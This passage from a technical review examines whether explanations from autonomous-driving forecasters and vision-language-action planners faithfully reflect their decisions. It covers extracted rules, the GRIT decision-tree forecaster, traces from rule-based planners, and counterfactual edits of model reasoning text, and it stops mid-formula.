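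Cao, Yang and Li (2023), in *Discovering Intrinsic Spatial-Temporal Logic Rules to Explain Human Actions*, learned rules about people from the recorded movements of pedestrians and basketball players. Each rule combines facts about someone's past actions with relations in space and time, such as "in front of" or "before". The probability of an action $\kappa$ depends on a learned weight $w_f$ for each rule and on the number of ways $n_f$ in which past events satisfy that rule:

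$$p(\kappa)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\, n_f(\kappa)\Big).$$

If a rule has a weight of 0.7 and past events satisfy it in two ways, it multiplies the action's weight by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4. The rules are meant to explain pedestrians' behavior, but they also compute the prediction, so they are a faithful account of that step. They don't explain why the neural network that generates them produced these particular rules. If a developer printed the same rules beside a separately trained forecaster, they would still be claims about pedestrians, but not necessarily a faithful account of how the forecaster makes its predictions.

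A compliance check tests a finished trajectory against a rule. It can show that a decision is justifiable, meaning that someone can explain why it was good without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, uses the term in this sense. The forecaster that follows the lead car passes a check on yielding in all 50 scenes with both a pedestrian and a braking lead car, although it never used information about the pedestrian. TraCS, designed by Kohaut and colleagues, also calculates compliance, but its score can reshape the forecast. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey, covers rule extraction and rule conformity in separate chapters.

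Some checks also correct the violations they find. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a guard to a trained driving planner to limit its final commands. Each of the guard's five rules sets one limit on throttle, brake or steering, based on established models of safe distances and vehicle motion. If the planner commands 30 per cent braking and a rule requires at least 50, the rule explains the additional 20 percentage points but not the original 30. If the planner commands 60 per cent, the rule explains none of the braking.

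### Recent work on driving and game-playing agents

Much of the recent work on extraction concerns agents that choose actions, so it is more relevant to planners than to forecasters. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so a tree that copies it imperfectly can end up in situations that the agent's records don't cover. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with the DAgger algorithm, which repeatedly collects situations reached by both the agent and the tree and refits the tree to the agent's choices in them. A forecaster tested on recorded traffic doesn't have this problem, because its predictions can't change the recording.

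When actions are discrete, researchers usually measure fidelity as agreement, as *ReShap* (2026) does for game-playing agents. For continuous actions, *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared error between the rules' actions and the original agent's. It also compares their rewards, which measure performance rather than fidelity. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one simple model agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 82.9 per cent of its actions but played badly. A decision tree for another game agreed with its agent on only 54.7 per cent of actions but outperformed it. Presumably a few moves matter much more than the rest, as the five scenes do at the crosswalk.

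A tree can also match a model's success rate while behaving differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that imitates a network controlling a continuous force. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it switched the direction of the force rapidly where the network applied it smoothly. Similarly, a tree fitted to a planner that slows gently could avoid every collision by alternating between hard braking and acceleration, but it would be a poor explanation of how the planner drives.

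*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits trees to a shield, a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, on a simulated highway. According to these trees, the car may not switch lanes when another car is next to it in the adjacent lane. This explains why an action was unavailable, but not why the agent chose one of the remaining actions over the others. The study also compares the sizes of the trees and the shield, and finds that a hierarchy of trees is usually more compact than a single tree.

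Making a learned rule readable can change it. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) describes a method that learns logical formulas for scoring a planner's options. Each position in a formula has learned weights for alternatives such as "and" and "or", and the readable version keeps only the most probable one. In an invented example, "and" has a weight of 0.55, "or" has a weight of 0.45, and two conditions score 0.9 and 0.1. If "and" returns the lower score and "or" the higher, the weighted average is 0.46, but the readable rule gives 0.1. The readable rule describes the planner's scoring exactly only if the planner uses that version when it drives.

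Agreement, squared error and reward all depend only on behaviour, so a tree that confused pedestrians with braking lead cars could score well on any of them. User studies don't establish that a tree is faithful either. In one driving study that Kuznietsov and colleagues review, Omeiza and colleagues tested how explanations derived from decision trees affected people's understanding and their sense of the system's accountability. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully such a substitute represents the original model.

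### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read, rather than rely on fitted explanations for important decisions. A fitted rule that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, but any other fitted rule is wrong in some cases. If a rule agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them.

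Rudin also argues that a rule may match a model's predictions closely while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. If so, ProPublica made the same mistake as the analyst with the pedestrian rule. Rudin suggests calling fitted models of this kind "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

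Rudin's claim that a fitted explanation must be wrong is too strong. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a program can convert an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Such a tree can't depend on a feature that the ensemble ignores. But this result supports her view that a perfect explanation makes the original model unnecessary, and the method doesn't apply to neural forecasters.

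Her argument about trust is also weaker when users know where a rule fails. If nearly all the errors fall in one leaf, an engineer can ignore that leaf and use the others. This helps the engineer predict the forecaster's output, but not find its cause.

A company may need to explain the behaviour of a network it already has on the road. Stan and colleagues recommend extracting rules when an organisation needs reasons without retraining its network. That seems sensible for finding patterns to investigate, but the extracted rules may still be unfaithful to the network.

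The larger disagreement is about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin denies that they generally are, especially when the data have meaningful, structured features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. Forecasting data have such features at least partly, since they consist of tracks and maps instead of raw images.

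### GRIT, a forecaster built from decision trees

Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, put this to a test on the road. GRIT predicts which exit a vehicle will take from a junction or roundabout. For each possible goal $G$, a decision tree turns nine readable features $x$, such as speed and whether the vehicle is in the correct lane, into a likelihood $L(x\mid G)$. GRIT then combines the likelihood with $P(G)$, the frequency of that goal in the training data:

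$$P(G\mid x)=\frac{L(x\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}L(x\mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every branch. For example, a vehicle is in the correct lane for going straight on, which multiplies the likelihood by 1.97, but it points more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the left, which multiplies it by 0.30. The result is 0.291, allowing for rounding. GRIT carries out these exact steps, so the path through the tree needs no fidelity score. The path explains how the model reaches its result but not why the driver acts, since the direction the car is pointing isn't the driver's reason for turning left.

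An explanation that lists only the branches on the path also leaves out the goal frequencies, which can be important. In one case that Brewitt and colleagues report, the likelihoods were 0.049 for going straight on and 0.924 for turning left, a ratio of 19 to 1 in favour of turning. The final probabilities were 0.20 and 0.80, a ratio of only 4 to 1, so the goal frequencies must have favoured going straight on by nearly 5 to 1.

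Because the trees are the model, a logic solver can check their behaviour for all combinations of feature values, including ones that never occur in the recordings. Brewitt and colleagues tested whether being in the correct lane for a goal ever lowers its likelihood when all other features stay the same. It never did in 43 of the 47 trees, and the solver produced a counterexample for each of the other four. For a similar expectation about vehicles that stop for oncoming traffic, 44 trees passed. (Some of the solver's scenes are strange. The case with the 19 to 1 ratio came from a search of this kind, and its vehicle is stationary but still decelerating.)

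GRIT was about as accurate as a neural network trained on the raw tracks at two of the four test locations and slightly less accurate at the other two. Brewitt and colleagues suggest the network may extract information missing from the nine features. GRIT's accuracy is reasonable support for Rudin on a narrow task. But the researchers trained GRIT for each location separately, marked the possible goals by hand, and predicted exits instead of full trajectories, so the result doesn't show that readable trees could match a modern forecaster on unfamiliar streets.

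Interpretable models typically require this kind of preparation. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that they need extensive domain knowledge and may not scale to more complex decisions. They add that many of the people affected by these systems still lack the expertise to understand them. Rudin accepts that readable models take more work, but argues that for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

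Some newer designs make only part of a forecaster readable. *Recall to Predict* (2026) describes a model that retrieves typical motions from a learned collection and adjusts them to fit the scene. The paper tests the model on Argoverse 2 and claims that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. An engineer can see which motions the model started from, but not why the network retrieved them.

Brewitt and colleagues propose narrowing the accuracy gap another way, by training GRIT's trees to imitate a neural network, since other researchers have found that such trees can be more accurate than trees trained from scratch. The resulting tree would faithfully explain the forecasts if the car used it to make them. If the car kept using the network, the tree would be a post-hoc explanation, and an engineer would have to look for scenes where it disagrees with the network.

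## Reasons learned from a rule-based planner's records

When a rule-based planner chooses a path, it can record the constraints that applied, the options it considered and their scores. This decision trace is a faithful explanation of the choice because the planner produces it while choosing. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such traces to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to write reasoning based on the trace before it generates a trajectory. They argue that this ties the reasoning to the action "by construction". That is true of the planners that produced the traces, but the researchers don't show that it is true of the VLA.

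### From a planner's run to a training text

Gao and colleagues ran three rule-based planners in simulation on scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) stays in the centre of its lane and sets its speed based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. IDM-MOBIL adds a lane-changing rule meant to limit the braking a lane change causes. PDM-Closed generates candidate trajectories, rejects those that fail its safety and progress checks, and picks the highest-scoring one that remains.

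Each planner drives well only in some situations, so Gao and colleagues sorted the scenes into 59 types, such as "stopping at a crosswalk", and by default used the planner that scored best on each type. They kept a run only if the planner finished it without colliding or leaving the road.

The raw traces use different variables for each planner and contain clutter such as loop counters. A program converts each trace into a text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. A concise version gives the planner's decision at each step, and a detailed version also describes how the planner reached it.

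The resulting data set has 77,558 examples from 520 nuPlan scenarios. Gao and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model that can process images and has about 4 billion parameters. They also trained versions that produced only the trajectory.

| Text the VLA learns to write | ADE at 3 s, three cameras | Miss rate, three cameras | ADE at 3 s, eight cameras | Miss rate, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
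| None | 0.47 | 8.30% | 0.54 | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 | 6.90% | 0.27 | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 | 6.40% | 0.26 | 5.99% |

The miss rate is the share of trajectories whose error exceeds a set threshold. With three cameras, learning to write the detailed text cut the ADE at three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26. The scores treat the rule-based planner's trajectory as correct, so they measure how closely the VLA copies the planner. They don't measure how well the VLA would drive, because its trajectories never controlled a car.

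### One red light in detail

In one training example from Gao and colleagues, a car approaches a red light at 4.3 metres per second. According to the concise text, the light is 11.6 metres away and the car needs 12.9 metres, so it decelerates at 0.28 metres per second squared. Nine more steps follow at half-second intervals, and a summary attributes the stop to the red light.

These numbers come from the planner's own calculation. IDM's standard formula for acceleration is

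$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap and $s^*$ the gap it needs. The text gives a target speed of 10 metres per second. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the formula gives −0.27, which matches the recorded −0.28 apart from rounding. No annotator watching a video could recover the reason for the braking this precisely.

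Most of the trajectory can also be calculated from the text. The light is 11.6 metres away at first and 9.4 metres away at the second step, so the car has moved 2.2 metres, and the first point of the planner's trajectory is at 2.17 metres. Subtracting each later distance from 11.6 gives the first nine of the ten points to within 0.1 metres.

A VLA that has written these gaps could therefore derive most of its path from its own text, so there is good reason to expect the trajectory to depend on the text. But the model might use only the numbers. Replacing "red light" with "stopped car" and keeping the distances the same might then leave the path unchanged, which would mean that the stated reason had no influence on the trajectory even though the text had a large one.

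### A faithful teacher and an untested student

For a scene $x$, the rule-based planner produces a trajectory $y$ and a trace, and a program turns the trace into a text $r$. The VLA, as the student, learns to give high probability to both:

$$\log \pi(r,y\mid x)=\log \pi(r\mid x)+\log \pi(y\mid x,r).$$

The last term lets the student use the text to predict the trajectory but doesn't require it to. A student that could work out the planner's trajectory from the images and the car's recent movements alone would do just as well on this term if it ignored the text. The objective also doesn't depend on where the text came from.

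Training somewhat encourages the student to use the text, because the recorded text it receives before predicting the trajectory is always correct about the planner and contains distances that are hard to judge from images. When driving, the student has to generate the text itself, so if it has learned to rely on the text, a wrong distance will produce a wrong path.

For example, when the teacher brakes for a waiting pedestrian, the student could infer both the braking and the words "pedestrian ahead, gap tight" from the car's falling speed. Its text would match the teacher's trace word for word, even though only the teacher had based its decision on the pedestrian.

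Gao and colleagues report no test, in their main experiments or the appendix, in which they edit or remove the text in a trained student and check whether the trajectory changes. They do claim that their training produces more consistent explanations than training on trajectories alone, but a VLA trained on trajectories alone writes no explanations to compare. Their evidence on this point is a single illustrated scene in which the text and the path agree. A direct test would change the distance to the red light from 11.6 to 30 metres in the student's text and let it finish the trajectory. (A 2026 counterfactual study tested the stated reasons of four VLAs by intervening on them.)

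### Other explanations for the accuracy gain

Gao and colleagues take the lower error as support for their approach. It shows that the texts are useful for training, but not that the student network uses its own text to plan a trajectory. Learning to write "red light at 11.6 metres" may teach the network to find traffic lights and judge distances in images, which would improve the trajectory even if the network never used the sentence. Tang and colleagues, who surveyed driving models, similarly suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as an aid to training.

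The results without text are consistent with this. Adding five cameras raised the error of the trajectory-only version from 0.47 to 0.54, so that version was probably making poor use of its images. With the detailed text, the error was 0.26 with or without the extra cameras.

Length could also matter, because each additional piece of text gives the network another round of computation before it outputs a path, whatever the text means. In the red-light example, the answer without reasoning has 427 characters, the concise one 1,567 and the detailed one 3,597.

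Two further training runs would help distinguish between these explanations. In one, the student would write its text after the trajectory, so the text couldn't affect the trajectory. If the error still fell to about 0.26, the gain would come from what the network learned by writing. In the other, each scene would receive the text of a different scene, as Kohaut and colleagues shuffled rule scores to test TraCS. If unrelated text helped as much, the gain wouldn't depend on the text's content.

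Gao and colleagues also conclude from the concise version's strong results that the active constraint and the chosen manoeuvre are the most valuable parts. But in the red-light example, the concise text also contains every gap and deceleration. A version with only "red light, stop" would be needed to show how much of the gain comes from the decision and how much from the numbers.

### What the planners knew and what the text leaves out

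According to the red-light text, the route has ten lane segments and 37 objects are within range. The student's prompt contains images from the front, front-left and front-right cameras and the car's positions, speeds and accelerations over the past two seconds, but neither of those facts. Some of the 37 objects may be behind the car or hidden by other vehicles, so the student has to learn to write a number that it can't get by counting objects in the images.

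A wrong count does little harm, but the same problem can affect the reason itself. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from the cameras, but the rule-based planner has the pedestrian's position and brakes. The training text then mentions a pedestrian who appears in none of the images. A student that learns to match such texts has to infer the pedestrian from something else, perhaps from the car slowing down. This is the kind of reasoning shortcut described earlier, caused here by an accurate trace. Eight cameras would show objects behind the car but would not solve this problem, because the van would still hide the pedestrian.

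Turning the trace into text also loses information and sometimes adds some. The detailed version includes "I must stop before the intersection", which sounds like obeying a traffic law, but IDM's formula contains no such rule and seems to treat the light as a stationary obstacle. The text for the final step describes a gap of 1.1 metres as less than the required 1.1 metres, and describes the car as needing to brake and then as holding steady. The student also learns to imitate these quirks.

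The texts don't name the planner, so readers can't tell which of its limits shaped the decision. If IDM stops behind a delivery van, "gap tight" is an accurate reason for the braking, but it leaves out that IDM couldn't go around the van because it can't change lanes.

A faithful trace can also record mediocre driving. Gao and colleagues choose teachers using a score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, comfort and progress. The best planner for each type of scene scored 0.98 when the car stops at a traffic light with no vehicle ahead, but only 0.53 when it waits for a pedestrian to cross and 0.45 when it stops at a crosswalk. The researchers removed runs with collisions and acknowledge that the student inherits its teachers' limits. But in several types of scene where the car has to yield or stop, the traces explain the choices of a planner that scored poorly.

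The method is hard to apply to models that forecast human traffic, because human drivers leave no record of how they decide. A VLA could learn a rule-based forecaster's reasons, but those would be the program's reasons for expecting a driver to yield rather than the driver's reasons for yielding.

### Labels written after the drive

People or language models usually write the training texts after seeing what the car did, so the texts can be wrong about the driver's reasons before any VLA learns from them. Gao and colleagues remove this source of error by taking the text and the trajectory from the same run of a planner.

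*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper about a VLA of the same name, reports three common faults in the explanations in earlier data sets. Some were too vague to name an action, others cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and others referred to events that hadn't happened yet. The paper's own data set contains 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a decision, such as "yield", from a fixed list and the factors that led to it.

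To write a label, annotators find the moment when the driver is about to act, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. They list possible causes using only the preceding 2 seconds of video. They then watch the next 6 seconds, identify the decision and explain it using the causes they have already listed. Human-verified labels make up about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest with a similar procedure, using the car's trajectory as well as the video.

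This procedure prevents labels from citing a pedestrian who hasn't appeared yet, but it can't recover what the driver was thinking. If a driver slows where there is both a pedestrian and a speed bump, the annotator has to guess which one mattered. Under the guidelines, annotators prefer the immediate cause, so they label a driver in a queue as stopping for the car ahead, not for the red light at the front. This convention makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show which cause the driver acted on.

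NVIDIA's researchers had GPT-5 check the quality of the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its judgements agreed with human ones 92 per cent of the time. People would therefore probably find the labels reasonable, which is evidence of plausibility.

*WorkDrive* (2026), a data set about roadworks, limits the use of hindsight more strictly. The language model that selects the causes is given three images ending at the current moment. However, it has to choose from lists of objects on or off the car's path, and that path comes from the car's future trajectory, so the labels still reflect some knowledge of the outcome.

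A planner's trace records the true reasons for its decisions, but the planner drives fairly crudely. Humans usually drive better, but a label written afterwards is a guess at their reasons.

Neither source ensures that the VLA acts on the reasons it gives. In its first stage of learning to reason, the VLA in *Alpamayo-R1* trains on text and trajectory jointly, with an objective of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues use. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that this "does not explicitly enforce alignment" between the two, so the VLA may explain one action and perform another. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore adds later training that rewards consistency. The warning applies equally to a VLA that learns from a rule-based planner.

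The accuracy gains have the same limits. On a set of difficult scenes, the ADE of the best of six trajectories at 6 seconds was 0.994 metres for a version of the NVIDIA model trained on trajectories alone. It fell to 0.928 when the model also learned to name simple actions such as "gentle decelerate", and to 0.868 with full causal explanations. Training on explanations evidently helped, but we can't tell from these figures whether the trajectory depends on them.

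### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, examined this dependence more directly. They built a set of about 50,000 nuPlan examples with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They gave GPT-4.1 the trajectory the human driver went on to take, and its instructions included the sentence "While the future trajectory is known, your tone should remain predictive". Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of the examples and sent back only two.

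They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, leaving out different parts of the data. These included what they call textual priors, which give the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal as text. The table shows results over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the recorded one, and the closed-loop score measures how the model drives in simulation.

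| Reasoning | Images | Textual priors | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to the planner's performance, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the images, but removing the priors made performance far worse. Song and colleagues propose that the planner mostly extrapolates from the car's state and history, and that its reasoning is a by-product.

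The red-light example from Gao and colleagues shows why extrapolation can work so well. The prompt gives the car's speed as 4.3 metres per second and its deceleration as about 1.05 metres per second squared. At that rate the car would stop in 9.0 metres. The teacher's path ends after 10.6 metres, so a student could get within 1.6 metres of that endpoint without using the light.

The equal scores show that reasoning isn't necessary for a good result on this benchmark. However, the table compares networks trained under different conditions, so it can't show how any one of them works. A network trained without reasoning may learn to extrapolate, while one trained with reasoning may learn to follow its text and reach the same score. For the same reason, the higher accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiments shows that the texts helped during training, but not that the finished VLA follows them.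 To find out whether a particular network uses its text, researchers have to change the text and keep the network fixed.

Song and colleagues also took the version trained with everything, replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it continue from there to the trajectory. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

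This is much stronger evidence than the training comparison, but the open-loop score is coarse. Over three seconds, it counts a path as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres off. If the new decision made the car brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the endpoint would move by 4.5 metres and a previously accurate path would still pass. The distance between the trajectories before and after the edit would have been more informative. The closed-loop result is harder to dismiss, since a car that kept following wrong decisions should collide more often or make less progress. Song and colleagues replaced only the decision, so the trajectory could still depend on the preceding description of lanes, lights and road users.

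Another of their tests checked whether the planned path followed the text or the car's history. They took a version further trained with reinforcement learning and mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The images and the car's current state stayed the same. The planned path followed the mirrored history and switched direction, while the text still gave reasons for the original manoeuvre. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

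Song and colleagues also found that, in the network's final layer, 27 per cent of the trajectory's attention went to the priors and 19 per cent to the reasoning. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but the 19 per cent figure does not support the idea that the network ignores its reasoning text completely.

These findings may not apply to the student of the rule-based planners. It also receives the car's recent movements as text, so it could take the same shortcut. But GPT-4.1's reasoning ends in a general decision, such as continuing a gentle left curve while slowing down, whereas the planner's text works through the gap and the deceleration at each half-second. Reasoning also nearly halved the error in Gao and colleagues' experiments but made no difference in Song and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues' student may well depend more on its text, and the test with the edited red-light distance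 would be a quick way to check.

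## Testing a reason by editing or removing it

Changing the stated distance to a red light in a VLA's text is one case of a general test. A researcher keeps the scene fixed, changes the meaning of the reason, and measures how far the model's new trajectory is from the original. As a control, she repeats this with an edit that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If the trajectory moves much further when the meaning changes, the model is using the content of the reason. If both edits move it equally far, the model may only be reacting to unfamiliar wording.

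The direction of the movement also matters. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard, under which overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the images suggest staying in the lane. A shift of half a metre to the left would show that the text has some influence on the path, but not that the car does what the text states.

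### Editing a rule in a logic module

The test is easiest when a program applies the rule. In the earlier crosswalk scene, the network gave "yield", "proceed" and "swerve" probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the yield rule raised "yield" to 0.64. The table shows how four edits would change that forecast. The size of each change is the total variation distance from the unedited forecast, the same measure used for rule influence.

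| Edit | Yield, proceed, swerve | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 | – |
| Switch the rule off | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Set "pedestrian waiting" to false | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Substitute a rule that favours proceeding | 0.07, 0.83, 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Rewrite the rule in an equivalent form | 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 | 0 |

Setting the concept to false removes the duty to yield, so the rule scores all three candidates equally and the forecast returns to the network's own. This edit changes the forecast exactly as much as switching the rule off, which means that the rule's whole influence depends on the pedestrian concept. If the change had been only 0.10, the rule would have favoured "yield" mostly because of some other condition. The substitute rule, with scores of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, checks that the forecast follows whatever the rule requires. (The shuffled rule scores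 served a similar purpose for TraCS.)

Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form serves as the control. The crosswalk rule in TraCS requires a trajectory to stay off the crossing or keep below 5 km/h. An equivalent version forbids being on the crossing at 5 km/h or more. The same combinations of facts satisfy both versions, so if TraCS reuses the same random shifts of the map, the forecast should not change.

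In systems that give facts degrees of truth, rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can change the result. If a program calculates "and" by multiplying, a condition with a truth of 0.9 contributes 0.9 when it appears once in the rule but 0.81 when it appears twice. A researcher who skipped the control could wrongly attribute this arithmetic difference to the rule's meaning.

She also has to decide what else may change. The gate in TraCS takes the rule scores as inputs, so editing a rule might open or close it. She can keep the gate fixed to isolate the effect of the scores, or let it change to see what the edit does to the whole system. If learned steps follow the rule, as in the planner by Wei and AbdAlmageed, she has to replace the solver's decision and rerun all of those steps.

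None of these edits can detect a reasoning shortcut. If the "pedestrian waiting" concept actually responds to the car's braking, setting it to false still removes the rule's effect.

### Five edits to a driving model's text

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to text by replacing what a VLA had written and letting the model continue from there to a trajectory. Song and colleagues had made one such edit before, but this study compared several edits on four models that other groups had built and released. All four models plan the car's own path, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasters.

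The models connect their text to the trajectory in different ways. AutoVLA writes step-by-step reasoning, then builds its path from a fixed set of small movements with that reasoning still in its context. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence that gives a manoeuvre and its cause, and a separate component produces the path from the language model's internal state. Both have the same architecture, but the Alpamayo-R1 model in this study had only supervised training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and its planner receives a learned vector instead of the written answers.

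| Edit | What replaces the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | The text is empty |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length | A string of dots and line breaks |
| Swap | A decision sentence from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow the car ahead |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite of the decision | Nudging left around a truck becomes nudging right |
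| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes proceeding because the path is clear |

The control was a paraphrase by a language model. With $a_{\text{self}}$ as the trajectory that follows the model's own text, $a_T$ as the trajectory after edit $T$, and $D$ as the distance between two trajectories, the effect of the edit in scene $s$ is

$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big).$$

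If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.5 metres. The distance is ADE, measured between two outputs of the same model rather than between a prediction and the recorded path, so it doesn't depend on how well the car drives.

Subtracting the control's distance is cautious because it can understate the effect of the meaning, since distances in different directions don't add up. Suppose a new meaning moves a point on the path 0.4 metres forward and the new wording moves it 0.3 metres sideways. The point ends up 0.5 metres from where it started. Subtracting 0.3 for the paraphrase leaves 0.2, half the true effect of the meaning.

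A distance in metres is hard to judge on its own, so Manalu and colleagues also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 annotated driving scenes from the DriveLM collection and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV collection. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, using the same seed before and after the edit.

### Which edits moved the trajectory

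The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column is the distance that the path moved when the cameras were blank.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
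| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responds most consistently to the meaning of its text. All three edits that change the decision move its path by 14 to 19 per cent of the blank-camera distance, while deleting the text has almost no effect. This is probably because the model can plan the same path from the images when the text is missing, whereas false text gives it information that conflicts with them. Testing only by deletion would have wrongly suggested that the text this model writes does not affect its path.

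Alpamayo-R1 responds clearly only to the language model's rewrite. On both sets of recordings, AutoVLA responds more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. ORION shows a similar pattern, and reversing its decision has no more effect than a paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content for AutoVLA and ORION.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the edits replaced different amounts of text. For the Alpamayo models, they replaced the whole explanation, which is a single sentence. For AutoVLA, they replaced only the justification for the action, so an earlier description of a pedestrian could remain above a new statement that the path is clear. For ORION, they replaced the justification after the recommended action, and may have left the recommendation itself in place. If deletion removed more text than these edits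 replaced, it would naturally have a larger effect.

The percentages also need care, because the blank-camera distance isn't how far the path would move if the model fully followed its changed text. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the text changes from "keep going" to "stop". Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would put its path over six seconds about 14 metres from the original on average. If the text instead changed from a half-metre nudge to the left to one on the right, the two paths would never be more than about a metre apart. An effect of 0.64 metres would be tiny in the first case but most of a full response in the second. The reported averages mix changes of speed with changes of direction.

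### Stating left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited outputs. They selected scenes where the text specified a manoeuvre to the left or right and recorded which side the path ended on. The last column below compares the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths.

| Model and data | Path ends on the stated side | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
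| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION chose a side too rarely to give a result. The two Alpamayo models match their own text about half the time, as expected by chance. This seems to contradict the editing results, in which Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to its text and AutoVLA was among the least sensitive.

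The two results are compatible because the text can agree with the plan without influencing it. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without using its text for the plan. Editing the text then changes the plan little, because the model still receives the original instruction.

For Alpamayo-1.5, the edits changed decisions about both speed and direction, and the average distance combines the two. The model could brake when its text changes to "stop" but respond the same way to "left" and "right". An edit can also change the path without making it match the new text. Reporting forward and sideways movement separately would help distinguish these cases.

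Road curvature may also distort the comparison. The side comes from the raw endpoint, but a statement such as "nudge left" usually refers to the car's position in its lane. On a bend with radius $R$, a car that follows its lane for a distance $L$ ends up about

$$\frac{L^2}{2R}$$

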